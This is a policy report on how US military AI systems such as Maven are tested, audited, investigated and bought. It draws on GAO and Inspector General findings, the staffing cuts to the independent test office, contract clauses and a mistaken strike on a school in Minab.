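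The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update and asked how Hegseth would limit them if the new version shortened testing. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends clarifying the existing terms because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

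### Legal review of new weapons

Directive 3000.09 requires lawyers to review any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that the armed forces plan to acquire or modify, and to decide whether it is consistent with US and international law, especially the law of war. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, lawyers carry out a preliminary review before formal development and complete the full legal review before fielding.

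This review is separate from the advice a commander's lawyer gives on a particular strike. A weapons lawyer might ask whether a missile can be aimed at one building, as a Tomahawk can, but can't know which buildings it will be aimed at ten years later or how old the records on those buildings will be. If software such as Maven isn't a weapon, it may not get a weapons review, and the lawyer who advises on the strike may see only what the software displays.

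The rule covers modifications, but the directive doesn't specify how much retraining must change a model to count as one. A new legal review after every overnight retraining would be impractical. The lawyers could instead approve a range of uses and error rates in advance and review the weapon again if a new version's test results fall outside that range.

To speed up these reviews, Hegseth ordered lawyers in September 2026 to finish reviewing counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Passive sensors and other non-weapon equipment won't face extensive review. He reissued the memo in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Ten days may be enough for a jammer much like one already in service, but for a weapon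 guided by a trained model, it is enough only if the lawyers can treat test results as part of the necessary information and refuse to start the 10-day period without them.

### Binding rules and optional advice on testing AI

Testing rules also apply to software outside the directive. The Pentagon's instruction on operational testing covers the systems it acquires in general, according to GAO's December 2025 review. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data, according to Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*. Otherwise, a model could score well because it had been trained on the test data.

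The Department of Defense gives more detailed advice in two guidebooks on developmental testing. It published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February 2025 and a companion on autonomous systems in September 2025. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, explains that instructions and manuals set out what programmes must do, while guidebooks help them do it. GAO notes that such guidance is generally not binding.

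Sean Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, points out that the binding rules set no joint standard for how much evidence shows that an AI system is trustworthy enough to field. Each service decides for itself which statistical methods are valid and how many trials are enough. One service could accept 100 trials without a failure, which only show a failure rate below 3%, while another could insist on 1,000, which show a rate below 0.3%, and both would describe the model as tested. If the Air Force approved a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers would not even be required to read the Air Force's results.

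Some retesting is justified because a ship's engine room is a new setting for the model. But if testers reported their results in a common format, they could see which trials they could skip. Congress has ordered a Pentagon team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards and testing procedures. President Trump's June memorandum also calls for standardised test methods and an AI test range, according to ARI's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*.

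In January 2026 Hegseth also ordered the creation of a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute, presumably including parts of a testing manual. Courtney thinks the board is too reactive because it deals with obstacles one at a time and doesn't create a standing way for one service to accept another's tests.

### Three tests with public results

In 2025, the Air Force ran a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each one, software teams built tools for battle managers, the officers who match aircraft and weapons to targets, and the Air Force compared the results with those of people working without the tools. In one of these comparisons, described earlier, the software was far faster than people, but some of its plans weren't workable.

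The Air Force reported that in the second sprint, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The number of solutions is a poor measure of reliability, because solutions to the same problem tend to share the same mistakes. Even if a program had solved all 20 problems without an error, its failure rate on new problems could be as high as 14%.

After a later sprint, the Air Force reported that 97% of the best program's plans were viable, compared with 48% of those that people made. The result suggests that developers can fix early faults quickly. But picking the best of several programs after a test tends to overstate how well it will do next time. The exercises also used prepared scenarios, so they couldn't test what happens when a plan relies on an old record. Even at a 97% rate, about one plan in 30 won't work.

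The Pentagon's AI office tried a different method, crowdsourced red-teaming, in which many people deliberately try to make a system fail. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models in two military medical uses, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot. They recorded over 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases, according to results published in January 2025.

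The 800 findings can't be converted into a failure rate without the number of attempts. The testers were also looking for failures, and several of them may have found the same one. Red-teaming is better for discovering kinds of failure that nobody thought to include in a test set. The participants also knew the work, so they could notice when a summary left out a drug allergy. A similar exercise for targeting software could ask experienced analysts to try to get it to accept a school as a target. Random trials could then measure how often each kind of failure happens in normal use.

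The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's 2024 accreditation pilot assesses finished image-recognition models against a common standard. Accreditation could save users from repeating the same tests, and it gives commanders a reason to ask which version of a model they have. The public accounts don't give the pass marks or scores, so a user can't tell whether an accredited detector met a 5% error limit or a 0.5% one, or in which terrain. Even a strict pass would cover only the model, not the records that people compare with its output.

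### Cuts to the independent test office

The Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational and live-fire testing independently of the programmes that build the systems. Its staff approve test plans for major programmes and judge whether the tests were adequate. On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to reduce its staff and drop any work that was redundant or not required by law.

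The office went from 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Military Times (2026) reports that it had recovered to 45 by September 2025. The breakdown by unit in the GAO's June audit, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), adds up to only 89 positions before the cuts. It may leave out two directorates that the reorganisation abolished, including the one for policy and emerging technologies, whose work sounds closest to AI. By January 2026 the cyber unit was back to nine of its ten earlier positions, but the space and strategic warfare unit had only nine of its 14.

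The office also oversees fewer programmes, down from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO doesn't attribute the whole drop to the cuts. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed its oversight. As a rough measure of workload, the number of programmes per position rose from about two before the cuts to almost four at the later staffing level of 45.

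The staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had too many programmes, were assigned to fields they didn't know, or both. A halt to work on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. The staff believe that these losses make it more likely that weapons will reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. They have an interest in saying so, but the staffing figures support them, and they are well placed to judge the risk because they no longer have time to read test data. Military Times notes that GAO identified a risk but did not confirm any case of a faulty system reaching troops. Such a case could take years to appear, and an office with fewer staff is less likely to find it.

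Much AI could fall outside DOT&E's oversight anyway. As of February 2026, the office oversaw just 15 of about 110 active programmes in the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand its oversight of them. Its staff fear that the services could choose this route to avoid some of the tests the law requires for major programmes. GAO made no formal recommendations but suggested that Congress consider requiring DOT&E to oversee these programmes in some form.

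### The case for faster testing

The Pentagon has a serious argument that its traditional testing is too slow. GAO found in 2025 that 79 major weapons programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, compared with 10 years for a similar group in 2019. An AI model tested after even a one-year wait could be several versions out of date. Soldiers without a working counter-drone weapon can also die while testers finish their report. Hegseth described the trade-off as a decision to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". In his January memo on AI, he went further and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

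His counter-drone memo requires commanders to weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using a weapon, and requires offices to reuse each other's test results. A service can't repeat a safety review for the same system and the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials will issue temporary approvals where tests suggest low or manageable risk. These rules are reasonable for a jammer that protects a base, but for software that learns, much depends on whether officials count retraining or deployment to a new theatre as a material change.

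In its December 2025 review, GAO agrees that the old approach is too slow but doesn't think testing is the main cause. Programmes often begin with unrealistic promises, and the problems become visible in testing. GAO found that Pentagon policy for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital replicas of the product and collecting users' opinions throughout. Policies for software and urgent needs reflected these practices more fully. Air Force test officials also told GAO that programmes traditionally didn't see test findings until the final report was signed, which delayed repairs for no technical reason.

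GAO made 13 recommendations to fix this. The Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. In November 2025, after GAO had sent over its draft but before the review came out, Hegseth ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline testing requirements. GAO didn't assess how that order would affect the problems it had found.

Some newer policy follows GAO's advice. A September 2026 instruction on software connects operational evaluations with the automated systems that deliver updates and has teams plan tests early in development, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. Developers could automate the comparison of old and new versions described above and run it with each update. Speed and testing conflict much less in software than in hardware, provided someone pays to have the tests written and keeps some of them hidden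 from the vendor.

The main disagreement is over who should judge the results. Hegseth launched Project Agincourt in September 2026 to speed up the use of autonomous weapons. Its leaders wrote in a letter, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems expand. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says a single task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment. The task force's testers would know the users' needs well but would work for an organisation whose purpose is to get the systems into service.

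Combat is the most realistic test and can reveal within a day that a drone loses its signal, but it is much worse at revealing that a target was wrong. In Minab, a unit that counts successful strikes would have recorded that two missiles hit the intended coordinates. It would have learned what the building was only if someone outside the unit had gone back to check.

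## Audits, inspections and investigations

Investigators are usually the ones who check a building after a strike, while auditors can start work without an accident. Auditors examine whether the data, controls and duties around a system are in order, relying mostly on records and interviews instead of running the system as testers do.

Testers, auditors and investigators can reach different conclusions about the same headquarters. Its reviewers might catch 95% of planted errors in an exercise, while an auditor finds that in the last war they cleared most warnings without opening the file. Or the auditor might find that everyone followed the written procedure, while an investigator finds that the procedure may have contributed to a mistaken strike because it never required a recent image.

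### Records an auditor needs

Auditors depend on what somebody recorded at the time. For a military AI system they need at least these records:

| Record | What an auditor can establish from it |
| --- | --- |
| Source, date and last check of each dataset and entry | Whether a decision relied on old or copied information |
| Model version and settings at each decision | Whether the version in use was the one that passed its tests |
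| What each user's screen displayed, and for how long | Whether a reviewer could have seen a warning |
| Overrides and dismissed alerts, with times and reasons | Whether people checked the output, and who accepted a risk |
| Outcomes, established without relying on the system | How often the system and its reviewers were right |

In a statement about AI at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) warned that the source of the information an AI system uses may not always be clear or accurate.

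Records of overrides, when people reject the software's recommendations, show little about the quality of review unless the auditor also knows which recommendations were wrong. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and reviewers reject 20. The review worked perfectly if those 20 were the only wrong targets, but if 100 were wrong, the reviewers missed at least 80. To estimate how many they missed, the auditor could draw 200 of the 980 approved targets at random and check each against new images. If 16 of the 200 (8%) turn out to be wrong, that suggests about 80 wrong targets among the 980, though the true number could be anywhere from about 45 to 125.

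Complaints are a poor substitute for that sample. Suppose 40 of 1,000 strikes hit the wrong building, half of them in cities and half in remote areas. If outsiders report half of the city cases and a tenth of the remote ones, the military hears of 12. An auditor who counts complaints would put the error rate at 1.2% when it is 4%.

The logs also need protection from the people whose work they describe. One method gives each entry a short code, computed from its contents and the previous entry's code. If anyone later changes an entry, the codes after it no longer match, and an outside office that keeps a daily copy of the latest code can detect the change. This method can't detect events that the software never recorded.

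Some programmes may not collect data on outcomes at all. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the 10 projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Officials on four said that their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's six tenets of responsible AI. Officials on six had identified risks in using their project in operations.

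Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the answers came from the officials themselves. Ten projects are also too few to generalize to 300. Even if GAO had picked them at random, a result of three out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

The tenets come from a 2021 memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that a memo isn't a department instruction. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the Pentagon office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026. GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the understaffing and define oversight responsibilities more clearly. The Pentagon agreed, although GAO thought the department was unlikely to fill the vacant posts.

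### The Inspector General's work on AI and targeting

The Pentagon's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which signs its newer reports as DoW OIG, is the department's internal watchdog. The law gives its inspectors access to the people and documents they consider necessary, but they can only recommend changes. A recommendation is "unresolved" until managers agree to it or propose another fix. It is then "resolved", and inspectors mark it "closed" after they verify that managers have acted.

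| Evaluation | Scope | Main public finding | Recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI governance, November 2024 (DODIG-2025-039) | AI strategy and policy | Key policies overdue, duties unclear | One closed, one resolved but open |
| Maven, February 2026 (DODIG-2026-055, classified) | Its integration at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) | Significant progress, but no formal process for setting priorities | One, open |
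| Targeting terminology and practice, February 2026 (DODIG-2026-056, classified) | Terms and best practices for targeting | None in the public listing | Two, status not shown |
| Civilian-harm plan, May 2026 (DOWIG-2026-084) | Progress on a 2022 action plan | No objective fully achieved | Two, both unresolved |
| Southern Command targeting, opened May 2026 | Whether forces followed the targeting cycle | None yet | None yet |
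| Follow-up on AI, opened June 2026 | Open recommendations from five reports | None yet | None yet |

According to DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s...* (2024), the inspectors originally planned to examine both AI policy and how the Pentagon's AI office buys and develops products. They found so much unfinished policy that they dropped the second subject and left it for a possible later evaluation.

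A directive defining the AI office's role was due in June 2022 and was still a draft two years later. More than 60 policy documents still assigned duties to four older offices that had merged into the AI office, and the new drafts would replace or cancel only six of those documents. The AI office and the Pentagon's chief information officer disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and therefore about who was responsible for it.

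The inspectors had good reason to examine unclear duties like these, which can lead to handoff errors. But they worked from interviews and policy documents and did not test any models, datasets or decisions. The Advana audit, which checked specific controls on a sample of systems, came closer to examining the data people use.

The inspectors closed one recommendation when the AI office produced an implementation plan, but this does not show that the plan works. To close the other, the office had to publish the directive and a related instruction, which an official told Federal News Network were expected shortly. DoW OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) lists the 2024 evaluation among those with open recommendations, so the work was apparently still unfinished in June 2026.

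DoW OIG's *Evaluation of U.S. Southern Command Joint Targeting Cycle* (2026) concerns actual targeting. It aims to determine whether forces in that command's area followed the six-phase cycle described earlier. The notice mentions neither AI nor Iran. Because vetting is optional, staff can complete all six phases and still strike a building based on an outdated record. The inspectors would learn more if they also rechecked a sample of targets against new evidence.

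### The civilian-harm evaluation and refused access

The fullest public report concerns the Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm, which had 11 objectives and 133 actions to complete by the end of September 2025. DoW OIG (2026) found that most of the objectives were more than half complete in February 2025, although its main text counts seven and an appendix counts six. That month, senior officials proposed abolishing the plan or shrinking the centre that supported it. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but commands had stopped work anyway, and by July 2025 the inspectors considered all 11 objectives at risk.

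One objective was to reduce target misidentification and the biases that contribute to it. The Army had reopened a school for red teams, which look for flaws in their own side's plans, but then lost the money for its instructors. Joint Staff and command officials told the inspectors that the wider cuts increased the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes.

The inspectors sent the Pentagon a draft on 30 September 2025, five months before the Minab strike, and published the final version ten weeks after the strike. The Pentagon's replies, dated December and January, account for only part of the delay.

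Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, rejected the inspectors' recommendation to write a plan for complying with the law on civilian harm. He argued that the department already complied because it had named a responsible senior official and its civilian-protection centre still had full-time staff. The inspectors' reading is stronger because the law also requires that official to oversee compliance with the policy and assigns the centre specific tasks.

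Colby's office also refused to let the inspectors observe a meeting of the plan's steering committee or use the software that tracked its progress. Officials said that units had entered their progress incorrectly, so the inspectors couldn't draw conclusions from the data. This is a weak reason, since inspectors would want to see how wrong the entries were. The Joint Staff said it had verified the commands' reports of their own progress, but the inspectors couldn't confirm this without the software.

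### What the public can learn from classified reports

The amount of public information varies by report. The least informative listing may be DoD OIG's *Evaluation of a Classified program FY 24-1* (2025). It gives a date, a report number, a notice that no redacted version is available and a referral to a freedom-of-information form, but does not disclose the programme's subject.

DoD OIG announced the evaluation of NGA's Maven integration in September 2024. DefenseScoop's *Watchdogs move to evaluate NGA’s Maven integration* reports that the inspectors started it on their own initiative. The finished report is classified, and its public listing, DoW OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*, withholds the text of the single recommendation.

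NGA's inspector general, who worked on the same evaluation, published a summary in NGA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). According to the summary, the agency had made significant progress in bringing Maven into its work and supplying it to the armed forces, but had no formal process for prioritising and standardising Maven's current and future AI capabilities. The recommendation, which the other office withheld, was to create one with milestones, a plan for upkeep and a way to handle users' requests. Publishing its substance did no obvious harm.

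The evaluation came out 18 days before the Minab strike and covered only part of the system behind it. NGA runs Maven's image recognition, but the evaluation's stated objective didn't include CENTCOM's target records or its reviewers' habits. The summary gives no accuracy figures, so readers can't tell from the phrase "significant progress" whether the detectors were good enough.

Even less is public about the targeting advisory, DoD OIG's *The DoD Should Standardize Terminology for Targeting*, which is listed with only a title and a count of two recommendations. It may concern a gap described in the civilian-harm evaluation. The Joint Staff had standardised the terms for confidence levels in its doctrine, which is only advisory, but hadn't set the level commanders need before they treat a target as positively identified. The Joint Staff replied that the plan didn't require it to.

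The gap matters because officials say that confidence in the Minab target was high throughout. If "high confidence" meant a 95% chance of being right in one headquarters and 80% in another, and each had 1,000 high-confidence targets, the first would expect 50 mistakes and the second 200.

A classified report's listing can show that inspectors looked at a subject, when they finished and often whether recommendations remain open. It can't show how serious the faults were, because a single recommendation might concern a missing form or a detector that regularly mistakes buses for launchers. It is also hard to tell what prompted a review. In March 2026, the month after the Minab strike, NGA's inspector general began a classified alert on the agency's support to targeting, but any link to the strike is a guess.

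NGA's inspector general has also begun two reviews of data quality, one of the basic map data the agency buys and one of the data it gets from foreign partners. But nearly all the new recommendations to NGA in the six months to March 2026 concerned its finances. By law, outside accountants must audit those every year, though there is no such requirement for an annual check of target records.

### Checks from outside the military

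Outsiders are more independent than the Inspector General but usually have less access. The ratings below are judgements based on how each kind of body normally works.

| Body | Access | Independence | Technical skill | Power to compel change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command investigating itself | Full | Low | High | High, if its leaders want change |
| Inspector General | Wide, though officials can obstruct it | Medium | Medium | Low |
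| National audit office | Wide in law | High | Medium | Low, except through the legislature |
| Legislative committee | Wide if the majority insists | Depends on party politics | Low without expert staff | High |
| UN fact-finding mission | Little access to military records | High | High in law, lower in software | Low |
| Journalists and image analysts | Public evidence and leaks | High | High with images | Indirect |

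Outsiders could identify the building in Minab as a school without the military's help. Amnesty International used satellite images to date the wall that separated the school from the base, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), and reporters found the school's website. But they could learn who had cleared a warning only from anonymous officials. A UN mission can reach legal conclusions from the same public evidence, but it can't order the US to hand over Maven's logs.

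Congress could demand the logs, but only if enough members want them. More than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon on 12 March to ask whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. Forty-six Democratic senators had sent a similar request days earlier. Democrats were in the minority, so they couldn't issue subpoenas on their own. A letter still puts a precise question on record, which makes a vague answer easier to recognise.

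In Britain, a House of Lords committee held an inquiry into AI in weapon systems and recommended in its December 2023 report that the government proceed with caution. Ministers normally reply to such reports but can reject the advice. The National Audit Office has a legal right to see government departments' documents, but it may not question the merits of policy. It could therefore examine whether the Ministry of Defence keeps usable logs, but not whether the ministry should use AI to choose targets.

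The most useful check would combine evidence from outside groups with access to the military's records. For the civilian-harm evaluation, Pentagon inspectors met nine human-rights and aid groups, including Airwars and Amnesty, to ask about the groups' dealings with the military. Inspectors could also compare such groups' casualty lists with the military's strike records. An earlier evaluation suggests this would help. In 2021 inspectors found that CENTCOM and its units had followed targeting doctrine but kept inconsistent records of civilian casualties, so CENTCOM couldn't prove that its units had complied with policy.

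### Secrecy and publication

Armed forces have sound reasons to keep some findings secret. If an enemy learns from an audit that a detector misses launchers under one kind of netting, it can use that netting. A report can also reveal which satellite took a picture or which informant supplied an address. Details that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, because an enemy who knows the model's version, its training region and the season when it performs worst may work out what the report withheld. Staff may also speak more openly to investigators if they expect their statements to stay private.

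The reasons for keeping audit findings secret apply to some facts much more than to others. An enemy gains little from reading that commanders could clear a warning without a new check, or that a recommendation has been open for two years. Publishing such facts would help people who cannot read the secret version, including allies who use the same software, families of the dead and most of the public. It would also make recommendations harder for managers to ignore.

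The Pentagon has often published findings while withholding other details. It released its Vincennes inquiry in the year of the shootdown and a redacted Kunduz report the year after the attack, but it has not published the Minab report. The civilian-harm evaluation is also redacted, but its findings and the Pentagon's objections are easy to follow.

A reasonable default would be to publish a short summary of every classified evaluation, stating its scope, the kinds of fault found, the number of cases examined and the status of each recommendation. If an enemy could exploit a technical weakness, publication could wait until the weakness is repaired or a fixed deadline passes. Someone outside the programme should decide whether to extend that deadline, because managers might otherwise keep a fault secret by never repairing it.

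### Incident databases and an accident board

Investigations of single strikes leave out mistakes that somebody caught in time. Suppose reviewers find 200 outdated entries on target lists in a year and miss one, which leads to a strike. Investigators who study only the strike see one error, but with a database of all 201 they could check whether most came from the same region or the same old tool.

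The Pentagon nearly had part of such a database. The Army was building a platform to store reports of civilian harm, and the lessons from them, in a standard format. Three of the civilian-protection centre's nine purposes under the law depended on it. The platform was due on 1 October 2025, but the Army stopped funding it after finishing three of five trial releases. The inspectors report that users had found it unusable. Even a working version would have recorded mainly harm that had already happened, not the errors reviewers caught.

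The public AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, relies largely on news reports, so it may include a well-known strike but rarely includes an error that an analyst noticed and corrected.

Civil aviation's confidential reporting system is a better model. NASA has collected safety reports from pilots and air traffic controllers since the 1970s, and the regulator generally doesn't penalise people who promptly report an unintentional violation. A military version could protect an analyst who admits approving a target without opening the file, unless the act was reckless. It would also need to record how many targets staff reviewed. If error reports rise from 50 to 100 while reviews rise from 10,000 to 40,000, the reporting rate has halved, but this might be because people have stopped reporting errors rather than because errors have become rarer.

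For serious accidents, the obvious model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates civil air crashes independently of the regulator and the airlines. A similar board for military AI could preserve the logs immediately after a strike, before anyone has decided whom to blame. It would investigate causes and leave punishment to others. At Kunduz, the general who commanded the force decided which findings would stand, and CENTCOM controls the release of the Minab findings. A board outside the chain of command would remove both conflicts of interest.

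Commanders could object that outsiders don't understand combat, might leak secrets and would take staff away from a war. The board could answer the first two objections by employing experienced targeting officers and data specialists with security clearances. The third is harder to answer, since officers can't spend days in interviews while defending a base. The board could collect the logs at once and delay most interviews, although witnesses would remember less by then.

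The transportation board can't order an airline or regulator to follow its recommendations either. Much of its influence comes from publishing them and the replies it receives. A military board that kept all its reports secret would have little more power than the Inspector General has now, so any law creating it should also require a public summary by a fixed date and a Pentagon reply to each recommendation.

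## Procurement requirements

An accident board can read a system's logs only if the software keeps them and the government has a right to see them. When a company supplies the software, both depend on the contract. The contract also sets who provides and owns the data, which tests the product must pass, who may see the results, and what happens when the vendor changes the model. These terms are hard to add later, because a vendor whose product is already in daily use has little reason to accept new duties without more money.

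Before Minab, some CENTCOM staff believed that Maven would check the age of records. A sentence in the contract stating who does this, repeated in users' training, might have corrected that belief, though a contract can't make an outdated record accurate.

### Clauses for each kind of fault

The status column in this table describes published US rules. Most military AI contracts aren't public, and some may go further.

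| Clause | Fault it targets | Status in the US | How a vendor could comply without reducing the risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset documentation and data rights | Data | Rights clauses in force, documentation standard due in 2027 | Deliver a long list of files that omits season and terrain |
| Acceptance tests in stated conditions | Model | Left largely to each programme | Agree to one average score over mostly easy images |
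| Trials with real operators | Workflow | General testing policy in force, details vary | Test rested experts on ten targets an hour |
| A named owner for each handoff | Handoff | Partly proposed | Name someone who has no power to correct anything |
| Notice of updates, and re-testing | Model and handoff | Left largely to each programme | Send daily notices of "general improvements" |
| Logging | All four | Proposed | Log the model's output but not what the screen showed |
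| Incident reporting | All four | Proposed | Report only software malfunctions |

If a contract defines an incident only as a malfunction, the Minab strike might not count, because Maven may have displayed the record as designed. A broader definition would cover any case in which the system's output or records contributed to a wrong decision, including mistakes that a reviewer caught in time.

Acceptance tests, which a product must pass before the buyer accepts it, have a similar weakness. The earlier detector that failed on most snowy images scored 88.5% on its test set, so it would pass a clause that required 85% accuracy overall. A separate minimum for snow would expose the fault, but only with enough snowy images. Suppose the contract requires 27 right answers out of 30, and another detector's true accuracy in snow is 80%. The chance that it passes by luck is

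P(27 or more right) = Σ C(30, *k*) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2³⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* = 27 to 30,

which is about 12%. If the vendor may take the test five times on fresh images, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 48%. With 300 images and a pass mark of 270, the same detector would almost never pass, even in five attempts. But a detector that is right exactly 90% of the time would fail the larger test nearly half the time, so vendors would need a margin above the pass mark and would probably charge for it.

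Trials with real operators also require the buyer's involvement, because only the armed forces can supply the analysts. The contract should state how many targets the analysts will review per hour and who pays to change the display if the analysts miss too many planted errors. Otherwise the vendor can run the trial, hand over a poor result and still have met its obligations.

Naming an owner for each handoff won't help if the owner lacks authority. If a vendor's employee receives every report of a bad record but only the Defense Intelligence Agency can edit the database, the contract also needs to name someone at the agency and set a time limit for a reply.

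The contract can set a threshold for when an update requires a new acceptance test. For example, the vendor might have to run the old and new versions on 5,000 images held by the government, and repeat the test if their outputs differ on more than 1% of them. The vendor then couldn't avoid the test by describing a large change as minor.

### GAO's review of 13 AI purchases

The best public evidence on how these terms work in practice is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The auditors studied 13 purchases at four agencies and read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025. Four of the purchases were military:

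- Maven's image recognition at NGA
- NIPRGPT, an Air Force chatbot
- Cyclops, which helps the crew of the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle with targeting
- Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to build shared AI infrastructure and testing services

The others ranged from face matching at airports to a chatbot for building maintenance. GAO chose the 13 for variety, so they can't show how common a problem is across the government.

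Officials at all four agencies, and at the Department of Commerce, described the same six difficulties: too few technical experts, unclear rights over data and intellectual property, slow purchasing, vague requirements, uncertainty about how to test, and unpredictable prices.

The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements, to get new capabilities as quickly as possible. NGA officials told GAO that they then couldn't hold vendors accountable for their weekly deliverables. NGA is now adding performance requirements for the models before it awards follow-on contracts. It also gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to larger purchases, a sensible way to learn what to require. GAO doesn't report what accuracy the new contracts require or under which conditions.

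The closest parallel to a targeting failure comes from a civilian agency, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which bought a model that assessed damage to buildings from aerial images. FEMA officials noticed that the model was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record of what they said. FEMA then chose to use the vendor for another 12 months, so its staff elsewhere could have relied on the model without knowing about either weakness. FEMA has since retired the system.

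In a second FEMA project, which helped towns write disaster plans, the agency used an existing contract to meet its deadlines. The terms of that contract didn't allow FEMA to require further testing after the award.

Data rights can also cause trouble long after a contract is signed. FEMA couldn't share the damage model's results with federal and state partners because it hadn't bought the right to do so. A military buyer with the same contract terms might be unable to show a detector's output to an ally, or to a rival company hired to check the results. NGA held a two-day meeting of lawyers, programme staff and contracting officers on data rights for Maven, and its officials still wanted more training afterwards.

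The government's rights in software depend partly on who paid to develop it. Under the Pentagon's standard clauses, the government usually gets unlimited rights if it paid the entire cost, narrower rights if the vendor shared the cost, and only the ordinary licence if the software is a commercial product. The Pentagon therefore tends to have the weakest rights over the commercial models it increasingly relies on.

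The contract should also cover the data that users create. When an analyst corrects a wrong label, the correction can become a training example. If the vendor owns those corrections, a competitor would have to start without them, making it harder for the armed forces to replace a vendor whose product performs badly.

Price can also affect safety. One company asked for about $300,000 per vehicle per year to license AI for the XM-30, or more than $500 million a year across the fleet, and the Army refused. Project Linchpin's officials told GAO that buyers often budget for training a model but overlook the infrastructure it needs afterwards. That later cost includes monitoring and re-testing, so they may be the first things a programme cuts when money runs short.

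The Pentagon can buy AI through "other transactions," agreements that are generally exempt from federal purchasing regulations. In July 2025 it signed such agreements, worth up to $200 million each, with four leading AI companies. Other transactions can attract companies that don't normally sell to the government, but GAO has warned that they can also reduce accountability and transparency.

In its April 2025 guidance on buying AI, the White House budget office told agencies to test products before buying them and to monitor them afterwards. It also said independent evaluations should use data that the vendor can't see and that closely resembles the data the product will handle in use. These are good terms for a detector, but the office's AI guidance generally exempts national security systems, so it probably doesn't bind a system like Maven.

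GAO recommended that each of the four agencies change its policies so that officials routinely record lessons from AI purchases, including useful contract clauses, and submit them to a shared government-wide repository. All four agreed. The change would have helped with FEMA's damage model, but it wouldn't require anyone to use a good clause, and classification may keep the most relevant military lessons out of the repository.

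### The January 2026 memorandum

On 9 January, Hegseth signed an AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself. The memorandum directs the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release, and makes this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models.

The criterion is the ability to deploy a model within 30 days, and it doesn't explicitly require commanders to use every new model. But vendors compete on this criterion, so it affects what they offer. If two companies have equally good models and one wants 60 days for safety tests, the company that is ready in 30 has an advantage.

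The memorandum also gave Pentagon officials 180 days, until 8 July, to add "any lawful use" terms to contracts for AI services, so that a vendor's policies can't rule out lawful military uses. Programme managers must demand open interfaces and enough documentation for another company to connect its software without the main contractor's help. This requirement could also help testers, because it would let them attach their own tools and replace a faulty component.

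In the memorandum, Hegseth created the Barrier Removal Board described earlier and listed testing, certification and contracting among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". He also says that decisions to fund or drop AI tools will rest mainly on measures of how much people use them and how they affect missions. Heavy use is poor evidence of accuracy, because a tool that helps reviewers approve targets quickly would score well on use even if they had stopped checking its output. The measure of mission effects could correct for this if it counted wrong targets, but the memorandum leaves the design of that measure to the AI office.

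### The argument for speed

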